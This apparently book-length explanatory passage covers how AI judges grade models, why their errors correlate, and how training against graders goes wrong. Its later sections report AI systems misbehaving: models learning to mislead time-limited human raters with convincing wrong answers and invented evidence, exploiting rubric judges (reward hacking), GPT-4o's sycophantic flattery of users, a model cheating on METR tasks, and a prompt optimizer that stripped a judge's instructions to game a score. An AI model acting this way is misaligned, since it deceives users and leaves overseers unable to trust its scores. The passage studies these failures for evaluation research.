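These are worst cases, but a judge that is weaker than the models it grades can come close to them in ordinary conditions. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by whether they give the same answers. A model that gets those 80 right and five more will match the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong. A better model that gets the same 80 right and 15 more will match it on only 85, so the judge will rank the worse model higher.

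Real models behave somewhat like this. Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, using as the answer key the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of the questions. The models' ranking changed a lot but didn't fully reverse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests with several judges. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked as correct wrong answers it would have given too, and to understate that of stronger ones.

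### Correcting many judge scores with a few true labels

If experts can establish the true scores for some of the answers, evaluators can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose the judge passes 75% of 10,000 answers from Model A. Experts then check 100 of the 10,000 at random and pass 73, while the judge passes 79 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on this sample was six percentage points too high, so the corrected score is 75% − 6% = 69%.

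This method is right on average whatever p and q are, because it removes whatever bias the judge has. In any one case, though, the correction is uncertain because it comes from only 100 answers, and with a noisy judge it can be less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. A better version starts from the experts' average, T, and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample:

estimate = T + λ(J_all − J_sample),

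where J_all and J_sample are the judge's average scores on all the answers and on the experts' sample. Setting λ to 1 gives 0.69 again, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For Model A the best value is about 0.56. The judge's scores suggest that the experts happened to get slightly better answers than usual, so the estimate falls from 0.73 to about 0.71.

The gain from using a judge is the factor by which it multiplies the value of each true label. Dorner and colleagues show that this is at most

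1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In terms of the two rates,

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (S(1 − S)).

For Model A, ρ² is 0.21 × 0.25 / 0.1875 = 0.28, so even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, 100 true labels give an estimate only as precise as about 139 would without the judge. The standard error falls from 4.6 points to 3.9. For Model B, ρ² is 0.15, and 100 labels are equivalent to about 117.

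The agreement rate is a poor guide to this gain as well, because some agreement is due to chance. If a model's true score is 0.90, a judge that passes 90% of answers at random will be right 82% of the time and have no bias, but the gain is only 1.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that if the judge is right no more often than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed a half and the gain can't exceed 2. Suppose 950 of a model's 1,000 answers are good, and the judge fails all 50 bad answers along with 50 good ones. The judge is right 95% of the time, as often as the model, but only half of the answers it fails are bad. The gain here is at most 1.9, however many more answers the judge grades.

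In the earlier example, the limit of 2 applies to Model B, which is right 80% of the time while the judge grades it correctly 78% of the time. The limit doesn't strictly apply to Model A, because the judge grades A correctly more often (81%) than A is right (70%), but the gain for A is still well below 2.

The proof assumes pass-or-fail scores, a judge that is right at least half the time and experts who label a random sample. It covers unbiased methods that use only the scores and ignore the type of question. Sorting the questions into groups first might therefore help somewhat, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests it rarely raised the gain above 2 for leading models.

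Comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's is also meaningful only if judging is about as hard as answering. When checking is much easier, the judge can be right far more often than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4, which is another reason to consider whether a task has short checks.

On MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain from pass-or-fail verdicts exceeded 2 only when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues cite rarely found gains above 1.5. A gain of 1.5 cuts the cost of expert grading by a third, which is useful, but evaluating a new model that may be better than its judge still takes nearly as many experts as before.

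### Ranking models with no true labels at all

Prediction-powered inference needs someone who can determine the true scores for a sample. When no one can, evaluators have only the judge's scores. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask what rankings can be inferred from those scores. They mostly assume that the judge errs in the same way on every model, so that p and q are the same for all models.

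For pass-or-fail grades, this assumption is enough. The judge would give a score of 1 − q to a model whose answers were all bad, and p to one whose answers were all good. Every other model's score from the judge lies between these two, and the higher the model's true score, the closer the judge's score is to p. With p = 0.90 and q = 0.60, the judge's scores range from 0.40 to 0.90. A model with a true score of 0.70 gets 0.75 from the judge, and one with a true score of 0.80 gets 0.80.

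The evaluator can see where the models fall on the line but not where its end points are, so can't work out the true scores. The models' order along the line is still correct wherever the end points are, as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. Model B fell behind Model A in the earlier example only because the judge had a different p for each model.

The result still holds if a judge treats its own answers differently from all other answers, but the evaluator then needs at least two judges and four models.

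With three grades, the line becomes a triangle. Each corner represents a model that gets only one grade from the judge (all 1s, all 2s or all 3s), and a model that gets a mixture lies between the corners. A smaller triangle inside it describes the judge. Its corners show how the judge grades answers that truly deserve a 1, a 2 or a 3. Every model lies within this smaller triangle, at a point that depends on its true mixture of grades. The evaluator can't see the smaller triangle, and two different smaller triangles can fit the same models but imply opposite rankings.

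Suppose a judge gives two models these grades.

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 35% | 35% | 30% | 1.95 |
| Model Y | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |

If the judge is perfect, Y is better. Suppose instead that the judge gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3, but makes no other mistakes. Then 60% of X's answers deserve a 3, and so do 40% of Y's. The true averages are 2.25 for X and 2.20 for Y, so X is better. The judge treats both models identically in each case, and we can't tell from its grades which case is true.

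Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of judges, because each new judge adds its own unknown triangle. But if one model gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, almost any plausible judge would put them in the same order. Merging the grades into pass and fail afterwards may not restore the guarantee. If 2s and 3s both count as a pass, a judge may pass nearly all the 3s but only some of the 2s, so p will be higher for a model with more 3s.

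KR-20, a statistic used in educational testing, can be computed without true labels, but it can fail to reveal a judge's errors. It measures whether the items on a test tend to rank people consistently. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) wrote short science answers with known contents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each for ten points. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so it couldn't distinguish the judge from a perfect grader. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how varied the answers were. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative, showing that the judge almost never rejected a point that was present but accepted 10.4% of those that were absent. In the notation used here, p was 0.999 and q was 0.896.

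### Learning from agreement between judges

Vossler and colleagues' proof uses only how often each judge gives each grade. If several judges grade the same answers, evaluators can also look at which answers the judges agree on. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), statisticians have estimated raters' error rates this way since at least 1979, usually by assuming that, among answers with the same true score, each rater's errors are independent of the others'.

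Suppose that half of the answers are good, and that three equally accurate judges are as likely to be wrong about a good answer as about a bad one. Each pair of judges agrees 68% of the time. If their errors are independent, each judge must be right 80% of the time, because two such judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

But judges who are right only 60% of the time will also agree on 68% of answers if their errors have a correlation of one third. In this example, each combination of votes is as common in one trio as in the other, so collecting more votes won't distinguish them. We need other evidence of how correlated the judges' errors are.

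Language models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

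Some of these matches may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong, and in some cases the models had agreed because the test was flawed. People also fall for tempting wrong options, so a match rate above chance doesn't show that the models have anything unusual in common. But the reason for a match makes little difference to an evaluator who counts votes, because nine judges who fall for the same tempting option still produce nine votes for a wrong answer.

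### How many judges a panel is really worth

A standard formula converts correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ̄, the effective number of judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄).

The same arithmetic limits what we gain by averaging benchmarks with shared faults. As the number of judges n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ̄, so with an average correlation of 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

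In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, while a simulation of independent judges with similar error rates predicted about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

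Kohli's answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority opinions. But the effective number was also about two on RewardBench, where the judges were much more accurate, so disagreement between people can't be the whole explanation.

Using newer judges from different companies doesn't seem to do much to prevent shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges made from five smaller open models, with two prompts each, had an error correlation of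 only 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

The three leading models were still a better panel than the ten small ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the small models when ties count as mistakes. The effective number of judges describes how much the judges' errors average out, but a panel also needs judges who are usually right. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%, which was still below that of the three leading models.

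A panel can still outperform all of its members, but it doesn't always. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product information for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the votes weren't enough to identify which one, because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

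Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten judges each grade 100 pairs of answers and tend to make the same errors, their 1,000 votes are not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of this size from one part of RewardBench. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated the votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation, which allows for correlated votes. On mathematics questions, the two methods gave almost the same results. Counting pairs instead of votes corrects the margin of error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the judges make in the same direction.

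### Weighting the judges

If some judges are better than others, a ranking should give them more weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this without true labels by extending the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses. They give each judge k a number γ_k for how sharply it distinguishes between models:

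P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the models' scores. A computer finds the scores and the values of γ together. In one test, the best judge had a γ of 3.5 and the worst had 0.05. If two models' scores differ by one, the best judge prefers the higher-scoring model 97% of the time and the worst does so 51% of the time, so the formula nearly ignores the worst judge's votes.

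On Chatbot Arena data, the weighted ranking correlated at 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. The weighted ranking put GPT-4 first instead of third, although GPT-4's lead over an early Claude model was far smaller than the margin of error. In another test with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That result is less persuasive because the reference ranking came from the same weighted method applied to more data.

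Xu and colleagues point out that γ measures how well a judge fits the ranking the method produces, not whether the judge is correct. Suppose nine of ten judges prefer longer answers and the tenth checks the facts. The method will rank the models with the longest answers highest and, if length is unrelated to accuracy, give the fact-checker a γ close to zero. The formula also fits the votes equally well if we reverse every score and every γ, so the researchers have to assume that judges prefer better answers to worse ones.

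The method also assumes that each judge is equally sharp on every kind of question, and that the judges' errors are independent given the models' scores and the values of γ. Evidence of shared errors casts doubt on the second assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that weighted voting, the best possible rule for independent judges, can fall short of the best rule when errors depend on each other. But more sophisticated rules need information about that dependence. In Kohli's tests, established methods of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the shared errors and choose a voting rule. When they tried this on eight sets of factual claims, it led them to choose plain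 majority voting every time.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Evaluators who can't say exactly what p and q are may still know roughly where they lie. Rearranging the formula for the judge's score gives

b = (S − (1 − q)) / (p + q − 1).

Suppose the judge gives Model A a score of 0.75, and earlier tests suggest that p is between 0.85 and 0.95 and q between 0.55 and 0.65. The true score must then lie between 0.60 (when p is 0.95 and q is 0.55) and 0.80 (when p is 0.85 and q is 0.65). This range is too wide to rank models with similar scores, but it rules out a true score of 0.90. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* derives bounds of this kind from outside validation of the judge. Anyone who takes the ranges for p and q from tests on older models has to assume that they also hold for the new one.

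*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds with a small set of true labels. Its mathematics shows that if we knew the judge's error rates, p and q, exactly for Model A, 100 true labels and 10,000 judge scores would be as informative as about 2,900 true labels, instead of 139. Most of the difficulty in correcting a judge is finding out how it errs on the model in question.

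In practice, Shen and colleagues use the true labels to estimate a likely range for each rate, and keep the final estimate within it. This makes the result vary less from sample to sample, but biases it slightly if the range is wrong. It can improve the estimate when there are few labels and worsen it when there are many, because random error shrinks as labels accumulate, while the bias from a wrong range may not. Dorner and colleagues' limit of 2 doesn't apply, since it covers only unbiased methods.

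The measured improvements are modest. In estimating how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers, the method's average squared error was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. It was more than 30% lower when the researchers also grouped answers by the judge's confidence and had few true labels. The method needs pass-or-fail grades. When bad answers are rare, it also depends heavily on knowing how often the judge gives good answers a failing grade. If 5% of answers are bad, there are 19 good answers for every bad one, so a small error in the rate for good answers (p) matters about 19 times as much as the same error in the rate for bad answers (q).

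### Testing how fragile a ranking is

Without true labels, evaluators can still work out how wrong their assumptions would have to be to change the ranking. Models A and B, for example, scored 0.75 and 0.736. Suppose that p is 0.90 for A and q is 0.60 for both. If p is below 0.88 for B, then B is the better model. The ranking is therefore unreliable, because a difference of just over two percentage points in how often the judge accepts good answers would reverse it. If B had scored 0.50 instead, its p would have to be below about 0.54 for B to be better, so A's lead would be fairly safe.

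Vossler and colleagues automate this kind of sensitivity analysis. They start with a judge that errs in the same way on every model, then let its errors vary more and more between models and see whether the ranking changes. They tried this on five benchmarks. The ranking hardly changed on the difficult science questions of GPQA, on MT-Bench and on a set of summaries, with correlations above 0.95 between the original and final orders. The correlation fell to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and to 0.86 on the competition mathematics of Omni-MATH, where the models' grades were so similar that small changes in the judge's assumed behaviour could reorder them.

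They also calculated 95% intervals for each model's rank that allow for uncertainty about the judge. On GPQA, 89% of these intervals contained the true rank, compared with 56% of intervals that allowed only for the choice of questions. On Omni-MATH the figures were 74% and 37%, although the "true" ranks there came from AI judges with reference answers.

A 95% interval that is right only 74% of the time is still too narrow. A sensitivity analysis covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include, and the evaluator has to decide how much of each is plausible. If the ranking changes within the plausible range, Vossler and colleagues advise either justifying a narrower range or collecting true labels.

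## What happens when a system is trained to please its grader

An estimate of a grader's errors applies to the kind of answers used to measure them. But developers also use graders' scores to train models, which changes the answers the models give.

In the earlier example, Model A has a true score of 0.70 but gets 0.75 from a judge that passes 90% of good answers and fails 60% of bad ones. Suppose the judge fails every bad answer that is clumsy and passes every bad answer that is polished. If training for a higher score makes the clumsy answers polished without correcting any mistakes, the judge will pass every bad answer. The score will then rise to 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 = 0.93, although the true score is still 0.70.

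Correcting the new score with the judge's old error rates gives a true score of 106%, which is impossible. But halfway through the training, when 70% of the bad answers are polished, the judge's score is 0.84 and the same correction gives 88%. The developer couldn't tell from that figure that the model hadn't improved.

### From ratings to a trained model

The best-known way to train on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first compare pairs of answers, much as Arena's visitors do. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives a numerical score to an answer to a given request. This step usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to answers instead of models. The language model then generates answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers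 more likely.

Training can go wrong because raters prefer a wrong answer or because the reward model mispredicts what raters prefer. Suppose one answer in 50 sounds more certain than it should, and the reward model scores these answers slightly too high because confident answers are usually better. Training then makes unjustified confidence more common. This can happen even if the language model has no information about the grader and nobody intends the result.

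Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write n answers to each request, and keep the one with the highest score. This method, best-of-n sampling, selects for the same errors.

### Goodhart's law

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," and describes several ways this can happen to a reward model.

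The mildest is selecting lucky errors. Let X be an answer's true quality and Z the reward model's error, so that the score is X + Z. If X and Z are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the expected true quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average. A company that publishes the best of 27 Arena scores overstates its model's quality in the same way. Expected quality still rises with the score, so under these assumptions stricter selection always helps, though quality improves less than the score does.

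True quality can fall once training takes the model outside the range where the proxy was valid. Suppose people rated answers that were mostly between 50 and 300 words, and the longer ones were better. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training may then produce 2,000-word answers that nobody wants to read. Even within the original range, length and quality may be correlated only because knowledgeable answers tend to be longer, in which case adding words won't make an answer more knowledgeable.

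A sufficiently capable model might also manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks suggests that some models are now capable of it.

### The true score rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far optimization can go before it does harm. They needed a true score for every answer, but enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) as the true ones. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for a smaller reward model's score and checked the results with the large one.

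At first both scores rose. The smaller reward model's score then kept rising while the true score, as given by the large one, peaked and fell. With best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures the distance from the starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, so it is zero when nothing has changed. The starting model's score is also set to zero. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives these scores.

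| Distance d | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score R(d) | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = 5, where the slope of the curve, 1 − 0.2d, is zero. By d = 10 all of the improvement is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than the starting model's. A developer who saw only the smaller reward model's score would think the model was improving throughout.

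Choosing the best of 60,000 answers corresponds to a d of only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, and a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), fitted its results better. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it on up to 60,000. They think the fall comes mainly from leaving the range where the reward model was valid. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

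No people rated the answers in these tests. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want. The experiment also can't show whether people would have noticed the decline.

Later studies found similar patterns, again using stand-ins for the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula from reinforcement learning also described how these models' win rates changed with distance. A quadratic curve fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

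Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable improvement depends on the number of ratings. They derived that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest divergence allowed, or d². Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks making the answers worse. Collecting more ratings helps, but slowly. If K is large enough, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the improvement by √2, or about 1.4.

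In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the results well, although log M without the square root often fitted almost as well. The researchers simulated the effect of training by reweighting existing answers, and they say the formula still needs testing with human preferences and actual training.

### Wrong answers that convince people

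In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human raters on tasks with known answers, to compare what the raters approved with what was correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

For the questions, they trained one model with a reward model that imitated human verdicts on such arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings to do the same for programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. They did this to imitate their raters, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

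The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the passage or run the program, and weren't told which version of the model they were grading. The table shows the share of wrong answers the raters approved, counting only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

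| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't taking less care. The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent, their invented evidence was more convincing, and their faulty programs were harder to read.

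These were small models with about 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time might have caught more mistakes. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. The language model saw so little of each passage that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. This left the model little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

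Chandna and colleagues report on ICLR Blogposts that they reran the Arena version with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and this time the true score rose with the reward. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human study.

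The study by Wen and colleagues still shows that training can produce wrong answers that people with limited time are more likely to approve. It is much weaker evidence that this happens in ordinary RLHF, where a sensible developer would let the reward model see the passage. Both studies suggest that the effect of training depends heavily on whether the grader can tell when an answer is right. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

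Newer models can be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed people's political views more than elite debaters did, although coached debaters matched an AI limited to human speed and message length.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

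OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the thumbs signal may not have been the only cause.

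Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't test for it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the good results, and it launched the model because users had responded well.

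OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the old version the next day. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The user trial wasn't a very independent check on the training, because such trials also measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, along with users' preferences and how much they use the model. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will score higher in both training and the trial. The testers were assessing something different, so their unease was more informative than its vagueness suggested.

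We shouldn't conclude that a few uneasy testers should always outweigh quantitative results, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. It did commit to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

### Training on rubrics and AI judges

A developer can also train on a rubric, with an AI judge deciding whether each answer meets each criterion. This extends reinforcement learning to medical advice and other work that a program can't score, and the developer can see which criteria the model is meeting. But the model can exploit both the judge's mistakes and the rubric's omissions.

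Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the answers separately and played no part in the training.

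Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. A weak judge makes mistakes on any model's answers, so the increases are better evidence than the starting figures that the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

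Rubric training also produced gains that appeared real. On HealthBench, the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. But HealthBench also uses a rubric, so these gains may not extend beyond its criteria.

The stronger judge didn't make up for the rubric's omissions. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric, but strong judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. For example, a reply about chest pain might mention every symptom on a physician's list but recommend the wrong dose of a drug. If no criterion covers doses, the mistake doesn't lower the score.

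Judges without a rubric have biases too. Recent ones tend to penalize padding, which may partly explain why they disliked the longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence that rewarding completeness caused the decline, but the result is a good reason to have some answers graded without the rubric, preferably by people who know the subject.

In real training, several of a grader's biases can act at once, which makes it hard to tell when a model starts exploiting them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge known biases so that they could see when the trained model began to exploit them. They also tested an AI agent that searches training logs for this point.

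### Ways to limit the damage

As training changes the model's answers, developers can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final true score. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and d = 5, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a score of about 4.2 for one round and 4.9 for four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, assumptions they hadn't tested.

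New ratings correct the reward model where it mispredicts what raters will approve, but not where the raters are wrong. If raters approve 65% of a model's wrong answers, a reward model trained on the new ratings will learn to reward most of those answers. Giving raters more time or better tools would probably help more than asking the same people again.

A held-out grader, one that plays no part in training, can reveal exploitation, as the panel did for Mahmoud and colleagues. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another family, on questions unlike those in training, but acknowledges that the stronger judge "is not ground truth". AI judges share many errors, and comparing their scores won't reveal a mistake that both make. The held-out grader also becomes less independent if the developer uses it to choose among many versions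 of a model, because the developer may pick a version that the grader happens to overrate.

Stopping training early keeps the improvement a model made before its true score started to fall. In the illustrative curve, stopping at d = 5 preserves the full 2.5 points. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training score doesn't show when the true score is about to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria.

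In their four training runs, this signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. That is encouraging, especially for teams that can't afford a panel. But the panel graded against the same rubric, so the signal may miss faults that the rubric leaves out.

Other remedies make the grader harder to exploit. Developers can combine several reward models, but an earlier study cited by Aouad and colleagues found that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. Repairing the rubric first seems a useful complement to dropping criteria, which can't add a missing one.

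Programs can check some things more reliably than either people or AI judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems in which one AI model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise a score. In one case, the task was to bring an AI judge's ratings closer to a set of reference ratings, and the rewriting model removed the judge's grading instructions. The judge stopped giving usable ratings, and the software substituted a middling score for each. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale, so the system accepted the change.

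Wahi's solution is to accept a change only if it passes simple programmed checks and an AI judge also approves it. A check could easily have required, for example, that the judge's instructions still contain a rubric. The report comes from one engineer's experience with ten small sets of tests, so it is better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

A model can also learn to pass an automated check without doing the task correctly. Wen and colleagues trained their programming model on the results of two simple tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that often passed the raters' own tests as well. More thorough and varied tests would make this harder. For medical advice, a program can check that a recommended dose is within the approved range, but a physician still has to decide whether the patient should take the drug at all.

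## Why alignment is harder to grade than capability

Someone grading a model's alignment first has to decide what the model should be aligned with, which could be the user's intention, the developer's published specification, or human values. The same reply can satisfy one of these standards and violate another.

### Aligned with what?

Suppose a manager wants to get rid of an employee who is friendly but always late. She asks an AI assistant to write a reference that will get him hired elsewhere. The developer's specification includes the rule "Don't write statements that the user has said are false."

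| Reply | Manager's intention | Specification | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter praising his punctuality | Pass | Fail | Most people would object to the lie |
| A letter mentioning only his friendliness | Pass | Pass | People disagree about whether the omission is fair |
| A refusal | Fail | Pass | People disagree about whether she deserved help |

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that choosing between such standards isn't a purely technical question. Engineers can test whether a model follows a standard, but not whether the standard is the right one. Reasonable people hold different moral views, so a developer that builds in the values it believes to be true imposes them on everyone else. Gabriel therefore looks for fair principles that people could accept despite their different beliefs. These might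 be, for example, principles that many moral traditions share, or ones that people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society.

Gabriel acknowledges that the technical and moral questions still affect each other. Training a model to maximize a single number is probably a better fit for a morality that adds up benefits than for one in which some rights outweigh any benefit. An engineer who picks the training method may therefore favour some values without meaning to.

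In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) point out that most technical discussion imagines one person and one AI system, which leaves out everyone else the system affects. In the example of the job reference, that includes the next employer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives real cases of misaligned values from policing, welfare and mortgage lending. In such cases the user is often a bank or a public authority, and the people who bear the consequences never use the system.

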